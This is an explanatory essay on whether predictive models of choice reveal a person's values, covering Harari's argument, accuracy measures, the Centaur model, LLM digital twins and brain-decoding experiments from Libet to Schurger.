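# Predictive models of human choice and what they can show about a person's values

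## The claim that human decisions can be decoded

A predictive model of choice takes data about a person and a situation and outputs the choice the person is likely to make, or a probability for each option. An online bookshop uses one to suggest novels, and a bank uses something similar to score loan applications. People have always guessed what others will do next, but companies and governments now have far more data and computing power for doing so. This has given practical importance to the old philosophical question of how much a person's predictable behaviour shows about what she wants or who she is.

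Some writers think predictive models of choice can show nearly everything about a person's values. They argue that human decisions result from biological processes, and that a strong enough model with good enough data could predict those decisions, then steer them, and finally judge them better than the person can. Others reply that no such model can capture emotion, meaning or the way people interpret themselves. The best-known advocate of the biological view is Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who set it out in the books *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* and in many talks and interviews.

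In a hypothetical case, Anna buys cigarettes on 95 mornings in 100 and says she wants to stop. A rule that always predicts she will buy them is right 95% of the time. But it contains no other information about her, such as whether she enjoys smoking, or whether she bought none on the other five mornings because she was trying to quit or because the shop was closed.

### Harari's argument

Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, as quoted in Public Discourse (2018), defines an algorithm as "a methodical set of steps" for making calculations, solving problems and reaching decisions. In remarks that appear in TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018), Harari said that "organisms are algorithms" and called this the big insight of the modern life sciences. In a Nautilus interview, *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he describes fear, anger and love as ultimately biochemical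 processes, which means a machine could diagnose anger much as a doctor diagnoses flu. It could rate a person's anger at 6.8 on a ten-point scale even while she insists that she isn't angry.

Harari makes three claims about self-knowledge in *Homo Deus*, which Torenberg reproduces in *Dataism (and a new podcast, first episode w/ Marc Andreessen)*. The first is that a human being is an assemblage of many algorithms, with no single inner voice or self. The second is that those algorithms decide deterministically or at random, but never freely. From these he concludes that an external algorithm could in theory know a person much better than they can ever know themselves. Briggs quotes another of Harari's arguments, that two beads plus two beads make four whether the abacus is wood, iron or plastic, so there is no reason to think that organic algorithms can do things that silicon ones will never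 match.

Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, summed up the practical side in the formula B × C × D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans. Nobody has put units on these terms, so the formula is a slogan, but it does imply that if one factor is close to zero, so is the ability to hack humans. Harari uses this reasoning in *A Future Without Free Will*, an extract from *21 Lessons*, to explain why people were right to follow their feelings until now. The Soviet KGB could have watched a man every minute of the day and still lacked the biology and the computing power to work out what he would choose.

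In Thompson's interview *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, Harari defines "hacking" a person as understanding what happens in their body, brain and mind well enough to predict what they will do. He says that whoever can do this can "usually" also manipulate, control and even replace the person.

For Harari's argument to hold, the algorithm only has to know people somewhat better than they know themselves. He does not claim it will be perfect, so a list of its errors does not refute him. In *Homo Deus*, a talk at the Carnegie Council on the book of the same name, Harari (2017) points out how low the bar may be, since people choose a degree or a spouse and ten years later think it was a stupid decision. But he uses two different standards, sometimes requiring the algorithm to understand a person better than she understands herself and sometimes only to do better than the average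 human being. A system could pick degree courses better than the average eighteen-year-old and still have less information about how Anna feels than Anna does.

### Prediction, preference and the score to beat

Much of the dispute depends on the meanings of four closely related words. *Prediction* means saying in advance what Anna will do tomorrow. *Decoding* means inferring a mental state or a coming decision from measurements of brain, body or behaviour, such as inferring a craving from her pulse. *Explanation* means identifying the causes of what she does, such as nicotine dependence or the kiosk beside her bus stop, which also helps answer what she would do if the kiosk moved. *Control* means changing what she does.

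Predicting, explaining and influencing a choice can each occur without the others. The rule "Anna buys cigarettes" predicts her purchases well but doesn't explain them. A doctor may explain her smoking in detail without knowing whether she will buy cigarettes on Thursday. A burst pipe that closes the kiosk prevents her from buying there, and this requires no prediction.

Her *choice* is what she does at the counter. Her *preference* is her ranking of one option above another, which may or may not show in the choice. Her *welfare* is how well her life goes for her, and her *considered values* are what she thinks is worth wanting when she reflects, as distinct from what she happens to want in the moment. The till receipts record only her choices, so inferring her preferences, welfare or considered values from them requires something besides more receipts.

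Then there is the matter of keeping score. *Accuracy* is the share of predictions that turn out right. The *base rate* is the share of cases in which an outcome occurs anyway, and therefore the score that a model gets by always guessing the most common answer. For Anna it is 95%, so a system that predicts her with 95% accuracy may have added nothing at all. Suppose a company fits her with a wristband and reaches 97%. The constant rule makes five mistakes in a hundred mornings and the wristband makes three, so it has removed two fifths of the error:

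(97 − 95) / (100 − 95) = 0.4

An advertisement would print the 97.

Accuracy can also make a useful system look worse than it is. A second system might flag all five mornings on which Anna does not buy, but also wrongly flag ten on which she does. It would be right about 85 purchases and five abstentions, for an accuracy of 90%, compared with 95% for the rule that always predicts a purchase. Anyone who wanted to help her quit would still prefer the second system, because they would need to know about the mornings on which she does not buy.

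People are not perfectly consistent either, so researchers usually compare a model of an individual with the *test-retest ceiling*, which is how often people repeat their own earlier answer. If people who answer a questionnaire twice give the same answer 80% of the time, a model that matches 68% of their answers has reached 68/80, or 85%, of the ceiling. But when a habit is lopsided enough, a model can exceed this ceiling without predicting any of the variation. Anna makes her usual choice on 95% of mornings. If her mornings are independent, two chosen at random agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so one morning predicts another with 90.5% accuracy. Always predicting her usual choice is 95% accurate, which is 4.5 points higher.

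### Five premises

Written out as steps, the argument from biology to authority needs all of the following:

1. Decisions follow regularities in the body and brain.
2. Enough data and computing power will reveal those regularities.
3. Whoever can predict a person's decisions can steer them.
4. Whoever predicts them better than the person does knows what that person values.
5. Authority over the decisions should, or will, pass to the predictor.

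These are separate claims, and evidence for one does very little to support the next, but Harari goes through them so quickly in his talks that they sound like a single claim.

The easiest part of the claim to accept is that decisions follow regularities, and Anna's example is enough to show it. Accepting this doesn't require denying free will, since a free person can have habits. Harari nevertheless puts a good deal of effort into denying it, telling Nautilus that science finds only deterministic and random processes in nature and that neither amounts to freedom. Randomness is awkward for his argument, because to the extent that a choice is random, no amount of data will give more than the odds.

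Critics object that Harari's "algorithm" is a metaphor that he mistakes for a mechanism. An algorithm in the ordinary sense is a definite procedure that someone could write down, and nobody has written one down for Anna. Calling her craving an algorithm means only that some process leads from the state of her body to the purchase, which no one disputed. Even a program that reproduced all her purchases might work quite differently from whatever happens in her. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, a critique by an evolutionary biologist with a doctorate in neuroscience, adds that organisms do more than process the data that reach them. They also change their surroundings, as a beaver does when it turns a stream into a lake and alters the habitat of every animal nearby. Harari states that the view of organisms as data processors has already won over most of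 the scientific establishment, but his footnote cites four books, and by the critique's count non-scientists wrote three of them.

Human decisions may still follow regularities if this objection is right, but "organisms are algorithms" no longer supports the claim that data will reveal them. A process can be lawful and still be unreadable from outside. The abacus comparison suggests that a machine could in principle do what a brain does, but it doesn't show how anyone would find out which calculation a particular brain is running. For that, Harari relies on a forecast about sensors. An e-reader already records which pages a reader turns slowly. With face recognition, he argues, it would also register when she laughs, and with sensors on or in the body, which in 2017 he expected within five to ten years, Amazon would know the emotional impact of every sentence. An article in Current Affairs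 replies that an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat faster, so a sensor reading can't identify the emotion without the context. Who is right may well differ from one kind of decision to another, and only measurement can settle it.

Harari uses a story about himself to move from predicting choices to steering them. He realised that he was gay at 21, and he tells Thompson that an algorithm following his eyes on a beach could have revealed it to him at 14. In the story, Coca-Cola has this information and Pepsi does not. Coca-Cola shows him a shirtless man, Pepsi shows him a girl in a bikini, and the next morning he buys Coke and believes he chose it freely. The story assumes that the advertisement works, which is the part that needs proof. Steering someone requires knowing what he would do if something changed, and a forecast only covers what he will do as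 things stand. The rule about Anna is right on 95 mornings in 100, but it gives a tobacco company or a doctor no way to change what she does.

The main problem with the claim is that it treats better prediction as knowledge of what a person values. Suppose Anna buys cigarettes on 95% of days, but says every evening that she won't buy any tomorrow because she is stopping. She will be right 5% of the time, and a rule that always predicts she will buy them will be right 95% of the time. By the test of prediction, the rule counts as knowing Anna "better than she knows herself". Harari's critics call this mistaking prediction for knowledge of a person. The claim is true and uninteresting if knowing someone only means predicting what she will do, but the rule's accuracy doesn't show any understanding of what matters to her.

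The eye-tracking story is Harari's strongest example here, because the algorithm would have found something deep and true about him that he had missed. But a person can have a sexual orientation for years without noticing it, whereas Anna has to decide, at least partly, whether quitting matters more to her than the next cigarette. A camera that followed her eyes would show only that she looks at cigarettes. Harari also writes in *Homo Deus*, in a passage quoted in a review in Inference, that a person has no "single inner voice". If that is true, it is unclear which of Anna's voices the algorithm is supposed to know better.

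The same conversation with Thompson contains a counterexample. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, describes a man who means to watch one YouTube video after lunch and realizes three hours later that he is still watching. The recommendation system predicted his behavior very well and also steered it, but Harris complains that this was not what the man wanted.

Harari forecasts that people will hand their decisions over to algorithms. He tells Noema that he isn't calling this good, and that the algorithms' wisdom may turn out to be "just a myth" that people believe. When Nautilus asks where giving authority to algorithms would be a bad idea, he names what to study, where to live, whom to marry and whom to vote for. The forecast could come true even if nobody learns anything about values from better prediction, because people may come to rely on algorithms for other reasons.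 People who follow a navigation app for a few years lose their sense of the city, and Harari expects manipulation to make feelings so unreliable that people will have to trust the machine, just as a pilot with vertigo must ignore his own senses.

The other claim is a recommendation, or very close to one. Erraticus (2021) quotes the argument that once the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than I do, it will "make sense to trust" it with more and more of my life choices. Counting mistakes requires a standard, which raises the question of whose standard to use. Critics add that humanism, the view that a person's own feelings and judgement should have the last word on her life, is a commitment about whose say counts, so a discovery in biology cannot refute it. Harari supports handing over these choices with the example of Google Maps, which people came to trust because it got them to the station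 on time. But a traveller using Google Maps picks the station and can see whether she has arrived, whereas in Anna's case the goal itself is in dispute. An assistant with her full record could order cigarettes every night so that she never runs out, or it could block her card at the kiosk, and her 95 purchases support either action equally well.

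## How well models predict what people choose

Harari's argument assumes that enough data and computing power will reveal the regularities in people's decisions. The broadest test of this assumption so far is Centaur, a language model that predicts what participants in psychology experiments will do (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*).

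The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, using data from 160 experiments, which they gathered into a collection called Psych-101. It covers 60,092 participants who made 10,681,650 choices, mostly in small artificial tasks. In a typical task, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing which pays better. The researchers wrote out each session as plain text, including the instructions, the choices and their results, and trained the model to predict the choices, ignoring its errors on all other words. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number, so Centaur still relies heavily on what Llama had learned from ordinary text.

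Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. It therefore had to predict the choices of people who were not in its training data, although it could use each person's earlier choices in the same session.

The researchers scored it by *negative log-likelihood*. Before each choice, a model gives every option a probability. The score takes the probability of the option that the person then picked, and averages the logarithms over all T choices:

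NLL = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(choice made)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave 50% to each of two options would score 0.69, and one that always gave 100% to the option the person chose would score 0.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Existing cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
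| Slot machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did (e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64). The existing cognitive models typically gave 57%. Psychologists built each of those models for one kind of task, such as prospect theory for choices between gambles. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments. With nearly a million test responses, chance can't explain the gap, but it is modest, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.18, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

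In a single study of four economic games, Centaur correctly guessed 64% of human players' moves but only 35% of the moves of an artificial player with matched statistics. Human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* mistakenly applies the 64% figure to a series of experiments, crediting Centaur with "up to 64% accuracy" across them.

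The other rows of the table show tasks that were not in the training data. Psych-101 includes a game in which spaceships fly to planets in search of treasure. Another team had run the same game with magic carpets instead of spaceships, and Centaur predicted those players' choices better than a cognitive model designed for the game. With a third slot machine added to the usual two, the cognitive model did barely better than random guessing, which would score 1.10, while Centaur did about as well as usual. For logic questions based on the American law school admission test, the researchers saw no way to build a suitable cognitive model, so they compared Centaur only with Llama. Centaur also did well on six further tasks, including moral decisions and economic games, though on one of them its lead over Llama was small enough to be due to chance.

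The comparison puts the older models at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each older model with one set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant and then test it on more of that participant's choices, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Some of Centaur's margin may come from this difference.

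### What Centaur's predictions depend on

People often repeat the choice they just made, such as pressing the left button, or switch to another. A model that sees their earlier choices can use these patterns to predict the next one without using anything about the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised cognitive models comes from these patterns. Centaur beat those models in some tasks even when the researchers told it nothing about the task. It fell behind them in other tasks once the researchers removed the history of choices.

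In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of these tasks, participants learn which kinds of tree grow well in which of two gardens. When Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of button presses, it still beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A model that followed this order would have predicted people's choices very badly, but Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.

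The last of these tests counts heavily against the idea that Centaur understands instructions, but much less against its predictions. The text still contained the participant's earlier choices, and many of them were not J. Someone who read an instruction to press J, and then saw a participant ignore it twenty times, would reasonably expect her to ignore it again. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it does use information about the task to some extent.

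The *Nature* paper contains a hint of the same reliance on history. In two experiments, one on choices between gambles, Centaur predicted answers better than the estimated limit should allow. The researchers put this down to patterns across successive answers, which the usual estimate of that limit leaves out. When they made Centaur predict each answer separately, it did only about as well as the specialised models.

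A shortcut such as "same as yesterday" captures a real regularity in what people do, and it would be useful to a company that only wanted to guess the next click. It is much less useful for finding out what a person wants. Suppose Anna gives up cigarettes for good on a Tuesday. The rule is wrong on Tuesday and right again from Wednesday onwards. Over a year it loses almost no accuracy, but it misses her decision to quit, which is what someone interested in her values would want to know about.

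Namazova and colleagues tested for this weakness by making Centaur run without a human to follow. In ordinary testing, the model predicts one choice, then receives the person's real choice, then predicts the next. In a *generative* test it receives its own choices instead, and has to produce a whole session. They used a task with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, which swap after 50 rounds. People and animals change machines some rounds after the swap. Centaur predicted the next choice better than plain Llama did, but when it ran alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stuck with the losing machine to the end. Llama, the worse predictor, behaved more like the learner it was supposed to match. (That learner was itself a simple mathematical model of learning from reward, not a group of people, which limits what this test can show about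 humans.)

They also used a task with human data, in which participants get either one or six free choices between two machines. People with six choices left explore more because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur's behaviour didn't show this effect, even though the task was in its training data and it predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialised model. This is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper, where Binz and colleagues ran Centaur alone on the same task and reported a human level of exploration and an average reward of 54.1, close to the human 52.8. The difference may be partly because the two teams measured different things, since a simulated player can earn a normal total while making its choices in an abnormal order. But the papers disagree about exploration, and someone will have to rerun the test to find out why.

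Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. A specialised model did better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at reproducing their behaviour.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted people's behavior well in a test of short-term memory. When Bowers and his colleagues made the lists longer, according to Bowers (2025), Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, where people usually manage about seven. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to. In the *Nature* paper, people took longer over choices where Centaur's probabilities were more evenly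 spread, and a statistical model using that spread accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the cognitive models. Both findings can be true, because Centaur's uncertainty may track which choices people find hard even though nothing in Centaur limits how fast it can answer or how much it can hold in memory.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* uses such results to make a general objection. It argues that Binz and colleagues never put Centaur through severe tests, and that a model without the basic limits of human cognition will behave absurdly under simple changes to an experiment. It adds that even if Centaur did behave like a person, it would be unclear what anyone had learned, because "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is concerned more with the mind than with accuracy, and calls Centaur a step towards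 a model of behaviour without cognition.

Binz accepts part of this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and that he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for theories. Live Science asked the *Nature* authors about Liu and Ding's test but received no response before publication.

The *Nature* paper gives an example of how prediction might help with explanation. Participants had chosen between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers started with a simple rule that people pick the product with more favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In all of these, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers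 revised the rule to combine the number of favourable ratings with the experts' reliability. The new rule fitted the data as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, is short enough for a person to read.

### Models of particular people

Centaur predicts the choices of whoever is taking part in an experiment. Its training data, Psych-101, contains little information about participants' characteristics, such as personality or income. The dispute over prediction and values is about particular people, so digital twins are more relevant. A digital twin is a model conditioned on one person's data and meant to answer as that person would.

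Park and colleagues (2024) made the method famous by building agents from long interviews with 1,052 people and having each agent answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as its interviewee would. The most quoted figure from this work is 85%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports 86% for agents that drew on both interviews and surveys. Both figures are the agents' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers when retested (the test-retest ceiling), so they shouldn't be read as the share of answers the agents got right.

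Toubia and colleagues (2025) built a public collection for the same purpose, Twin-2K-500, with more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its questions cover demographics, psychology, economic behaviour and cognitive ability. Here both figures are available. The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, which was about 87.7% of the ceiling. Dividing one by the other puts the ceiling itself at about 82%:

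71.7 / 0.877 ≈ 81.8

People's earlier answers predicted their new ones about ten points better than their twins did, so the twins fall short of Harari's standard. A twin would be more useful for questions the person hasn't been asked before, where there are no earlier answers to use.

### Good averages without individual fit

A model can score high relative to the ceiling without having any information about individuals. Suppose 100 people rate their trust in banks from 1 to 5, and 10 of them answer 2, 80 answer 3 and 10 answer 4. A month later the totals are the same, and 80 people repeat their first answer, so the ceiling is 80%. A model that answers 3 for everybody is also right 80% of the time, which is 100% of the ceiling. It also gets the group's average right and never misses anyone's answer by more than one point.

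Now suppose another model assigns a 2 to ten people at random, a 4 to another ten at random, and a 3 to everyone else. Its answers have the same average and spread as the real ones, so a chart of the group's answers would match the real one. Its expected accuracy falls to 66% (0.1² + 0.8² + 0.1²), and its predictions still don't identify who distrusts banks. To detect this, a researcher has to check whether the people with higher predicted answers actually gave higher answers. A correlation across people measures this, and its expected value for the random model is zero.

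Wang and colleagues make the same argument about experiments. Shuffling synthetic answers among the participants within each condition would leave the average treatment effect unchanged, but the answers would no longer carry information about individual participants. Conversely, a twin that always answers one point too high is wrong every time but still ranks people correctly, and a researcher can fix it by subtracting one point.

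They asked whether researchers could survey fewer people and use twins to make up the difference. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 twins and found that the twins could reproduce average human effects but provided little information about which people differed from the average. Many of those tasks had no obvious connection to the information in the twins' profiles, so they added an easier case in which a person's party is directly relevant to the answer, a study of what supporters of each American party believe the other side thinks of them. Newer models and richer profiles improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of people a researcher would need to survey.

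Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six language models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Overall accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, in line with the original result. They also correlated the twins' answers with the real people's answers on each question separately. Most of these correlations were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

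Correlations within a person looked much better. They measure whether a person's twin gives high and low answers to the same questions she does. They were medium to large, but this is an easier test, because people resemble one another. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with "I love my children" than with "I enjoy being cheated", so a twin that puts those two in the right order has not shown that it can tell one parent from another. The twins also tended to guess too high for people with low answers and too low for people with high ones, as happens when a model's guesses stay close to the middle.

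The twins also chose more rationally than people do. Suppose a light flashes green 70% of the time and red 30% of the time, in random order. The best strategy is to guess green every time, which is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess green on about 70% of the flashes, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). In the Twin-2K-500 version of this problem, 30% of the people chose the best strategy, and all six models chose it. Another task uses a decision about a vaccine to test for omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates in the text for five models, and these ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. People's estimates also tend to shift towards a number that the experimenter has just mentioned. Three of the models showed almost none of this effect when asked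 how many countries Africa has, giving the correct number, 54, at least 92% of the time.

A twin should make the same mistakes as the person it models, even though a company might want an adviser that avoids them. Zhang and Ma counted how many of 16 such effects each model reproduced, using the effects in the human sample as the standard. The two most accurate models reproduced seven each. A newer model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, was slightly less accurate but reproduced 11. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which model made human-like mistakes, and the newer model's result suggests that models may get better at reproducing them.

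Some professional opinions are easier to predict. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a specific company on a specific date and rate its optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They matched the results with 6,075 answers given by real CFOs between 2002 and 2025. The averages were close, at 56.6 for the model and 60.1 for the CFOs. Within a given quarter, the model's answers varied about 75% as much as the CFOs' answers.

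The 75% figure combines two groups with very different results. The twins' answers had only 26% of the human spread for executives who were answering the survey for the first time, but 90% for those whose earlier answers the researchers could put in the prompt. Given only the company's industry, size and location and whatever it could find on the web, the model produced a fairly generic finance chief. A twin resembled a particular executive mostly because the model had his or her earlier answers to the same questions. The model did more than copy the last answer, since its forecasts were still significantly related to the new answers after the researchers controlled for the old ones. But the random model of trust in banks shows that a realistic spread doesn't make individual predictions accurate, so the 90% should not be read as a hit rate.

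Peng, Toubia and colleagues later tested digital twins across a range of studies. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite that work among the evidence that twins can give biased answers that bunch together, and propose a correction. They tested the correction on film ratings. GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, received up to 250 film ratings from each of 500 users and predicted how each user would rate 250 other films. The average correlation between predicted and real ratings across users was 0.349. Adding the user's real ratings of the other test films to the prompt raised it to 0.406.

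The correction uses those same extra ratings differently. It measures how the twins' ratings of different films go together, for example whether twins that rate one war film highly also rate another highly, and then applies that relation to the ratings that real users gave. This raised the correlation to 0.516. Although the twins were poor likenesses of the users, their ratings contained useful information about how films relate to one another, while the information about each user's taste came from the user's own ratings.

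Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, studied a case where no such answers were available. They gave language models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. They compared the results with the person's real scores, with answers drawn from general population tendencies, and with the same models' answers without the posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral. Some of these were well behind the best by 2026, so a newer model might predict more accurately from the same posts.

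Di Cursi and colleagues also separated the results for people with low, middling and high scores on each trait, which shows differences that an average error hides. The models did better for people near the middle. For people at the ends, they often predicted scores close to the middle, or did well at one end and badly at the other. A very anxious person and a very calm one could both get a twin with roughly average anxiety, and the average error could still be fairly low because most people are nearer the middle than either of them. Supplying more of each person's posts didn't steadily improve either GPT-4, whose error stayed fairly stable, or the open models, whose errors fluctuated.

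## Reading decisions from the brain before they are made

Digital twins predict most accurately when they have a person's earlier answers to similar questions. Harari expects sensors on or in the body to detect a decision even before the person knows about it. The usual evidence for this comes from experiments in which volunteers move a finger or press a button whenever they like while researchers record their brain activity.

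To decode such a decision, researchers record a person's brain activity while she makes the same kind of choice many times, such as pressing left or right, and label each recording with what she chose. A program called a classifier looks for patterns that tend to accompany each choice. The researchers then test it on recordings it wasn't trained on and count how often it predicts her choice correctly. If she presses left and right equally often, guessing is correct half the time, so a score reliably above 50% means the recordings contain some information about the choice. The score doesn't show whether the brain activity causes the press or only accompanies it.

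### The readiness potential

The debate began with an experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his team in San Francisco, reported in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983). Five students watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. They flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow negative shift in voltage that comes before voluntary movements.

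When students said they had planned none of their movements, the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active, while the urge they reported came only about 190 milliseconds before. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act unconsciously.

People are not very good at timing their own experiences, so the team measured how far off the students were. Students judged that a weak pulse to the hand came about 50 milliseconds earlier than it did, and that their own movements came about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active. These errors are much smaller than the gap of about 340 milliseconds between the readiness potential and the urge.

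A bigger limitation is that Libet's team didn't predict anything. They had to average 40 movements to get a meaningful readiness potential, so they had no onset time for any single movement. Everyone also made the same movement with the same hand, so only the timing could vary.

### Left or right

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which people chose between two buttons. Participants lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger. They then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided.

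Seven seconds before a person decided which button to press, a pattern of activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice. Blood oxygen responds slowly to brain activity, so the researchers estimated that the underlying activity occurred up to ten seconds before the decision. The information was in how activity was distributed within the region, and overall activity there did not rise. The researchers also checked that the signal was not left over from the previous press.

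The paper describes the early accuracy as high, but the axis on its graphs for these regions stops at 60%. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the accuracy at 55–60%. Predictions from the scans therefore made 10–20% fewer errors than guessing would.

The lead of seven to ten seconds became much better known than the classifier's accuracy. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (2026) still describes decision outcomes as encoded at least 7–10 seconds before any conscious experience of willing. The classifier picked the wrong button on at least four in every ten presses, though that description suggests the outcome was already settled. A long lead also doesn't make a prediction impressive, since anyone could predict a month ahead, without a scanner, that a regular smoker will buy cigarettes.

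The researchers were more careful in public than many of the people who cite them. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, they said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these areas have prepared. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, later repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner. Their team included Soon and John-Dylan Haynes, the senior author of the original study, so it was not an independent check.

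### Single neurons

Electrodes inside the brain gave much higher accuracy. *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) reports recordings from 1,019 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients as they did Libet's clock task. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to find the source of the patients' seizures. In the medial frontal lobe, 17% of the neurons changed their firing rate before the reported urge, compared with 8% in the temporal lobe. A classifier using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, predicted the urge with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before its reported time.

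That figure measures how well the classifier distinguished activity shortly before the urge from baseline activity recorded 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the urge. The classifier did not have to predict which of two actions a patient would choose, and every trial ended in a press. The researchers also pooled the 256 neurons from different patients as if they belonged to one brain. With 37 neurons recorded together, accuracy was 73% half a second before the urge.

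Predicting movements would be harder for a device that monitored someone continuously. Suppose it checks once a second, detects 80% of the seconds just before a movement, and raises a false alarm in 20% of all other seconds. If the person moves once every ten seconds, 100 movements take 1,000 seconds and produce 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so fewer than a third of the alarms precede a movement.

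Fried and colleagues made some progress towards continuous prediction. Their program estimated when each urge would occur and missed only 2% of them. Its estimates were 152 milliseconds early on average, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds. In three patients who could choose which hand to use, the activity of the neurons also predicted the choice well above chance. Compared with the fMRI result, this is better evidence that the brain carries information about a choice before the person reports making it, but it comes from very few people and only from the last moments before the press.

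### Random fluctuation and a threshold

For decades, most researchers thought the readiness potential was the brain preparing a movement it had already decided on. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that most of it could be random fluctuation, which looks like preparation because of how researchers average the recordings.

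Their model follows a single number, x, the level of activity that can set off the movement. In simplified form, x changes over each short interval Δt as follows:

change in x = (push − leak × x) × Δt + noise

The push is constant and reflects the instruction to move at some point soon. The leak removes a fixed share of x, so it removes more when x is higher. The noise raises or lowers x by a random amount. When x reaches a threshold, the person moves, and x returns to zero for the next trial.

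Suppose the push adds 1 unit per second, the leak drains half of x per second, and the threshold is 3. Without noise in the brain, x would climb to 2, where gain and loss balance, and stay there, so the person would never move. Noise makes x fluctuate around 2 until a run of upward jolts happens to carry it to 3.

To obtain a readiness potential, researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards. In the model, x is always 3 at that moment, because reaching 3 is what started the movement. A tenth of a second earlier x was probably close to 3, since it changes gradually. Ten seconds earlier it could have been anywhere in its usual range, which averages 2. In between, the average falls away roughly like this, where s is the number of seconds before the movement:

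average x = 2 + (3 − 2) × e^(−0.5s)

That gives an average x of 2.1 at four seconds before the movement, 2.4 at two seconds and 2.6 at one second. (The formula is approximate because it ignores that x had not reached 3 earlier in the trial.) Plotted forward in time, these averages form a smooth ramp leading up to the movement. But x also rose to 2.6 many other times and fell back, and the average leaves those times out because no movement followed them.

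Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential up to the last 150 milliseconds, accounting for 96% of its variation. They also tested a new prediction that, if activity is always drifting, people should respond fastest to a cue that comes when activity is near the threshold. While people waited to move in their own time, they sometimes heard a click, which was their cue to press at once. Before the click, the voltage was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. People could not have been preparing for the click, because it came at random.

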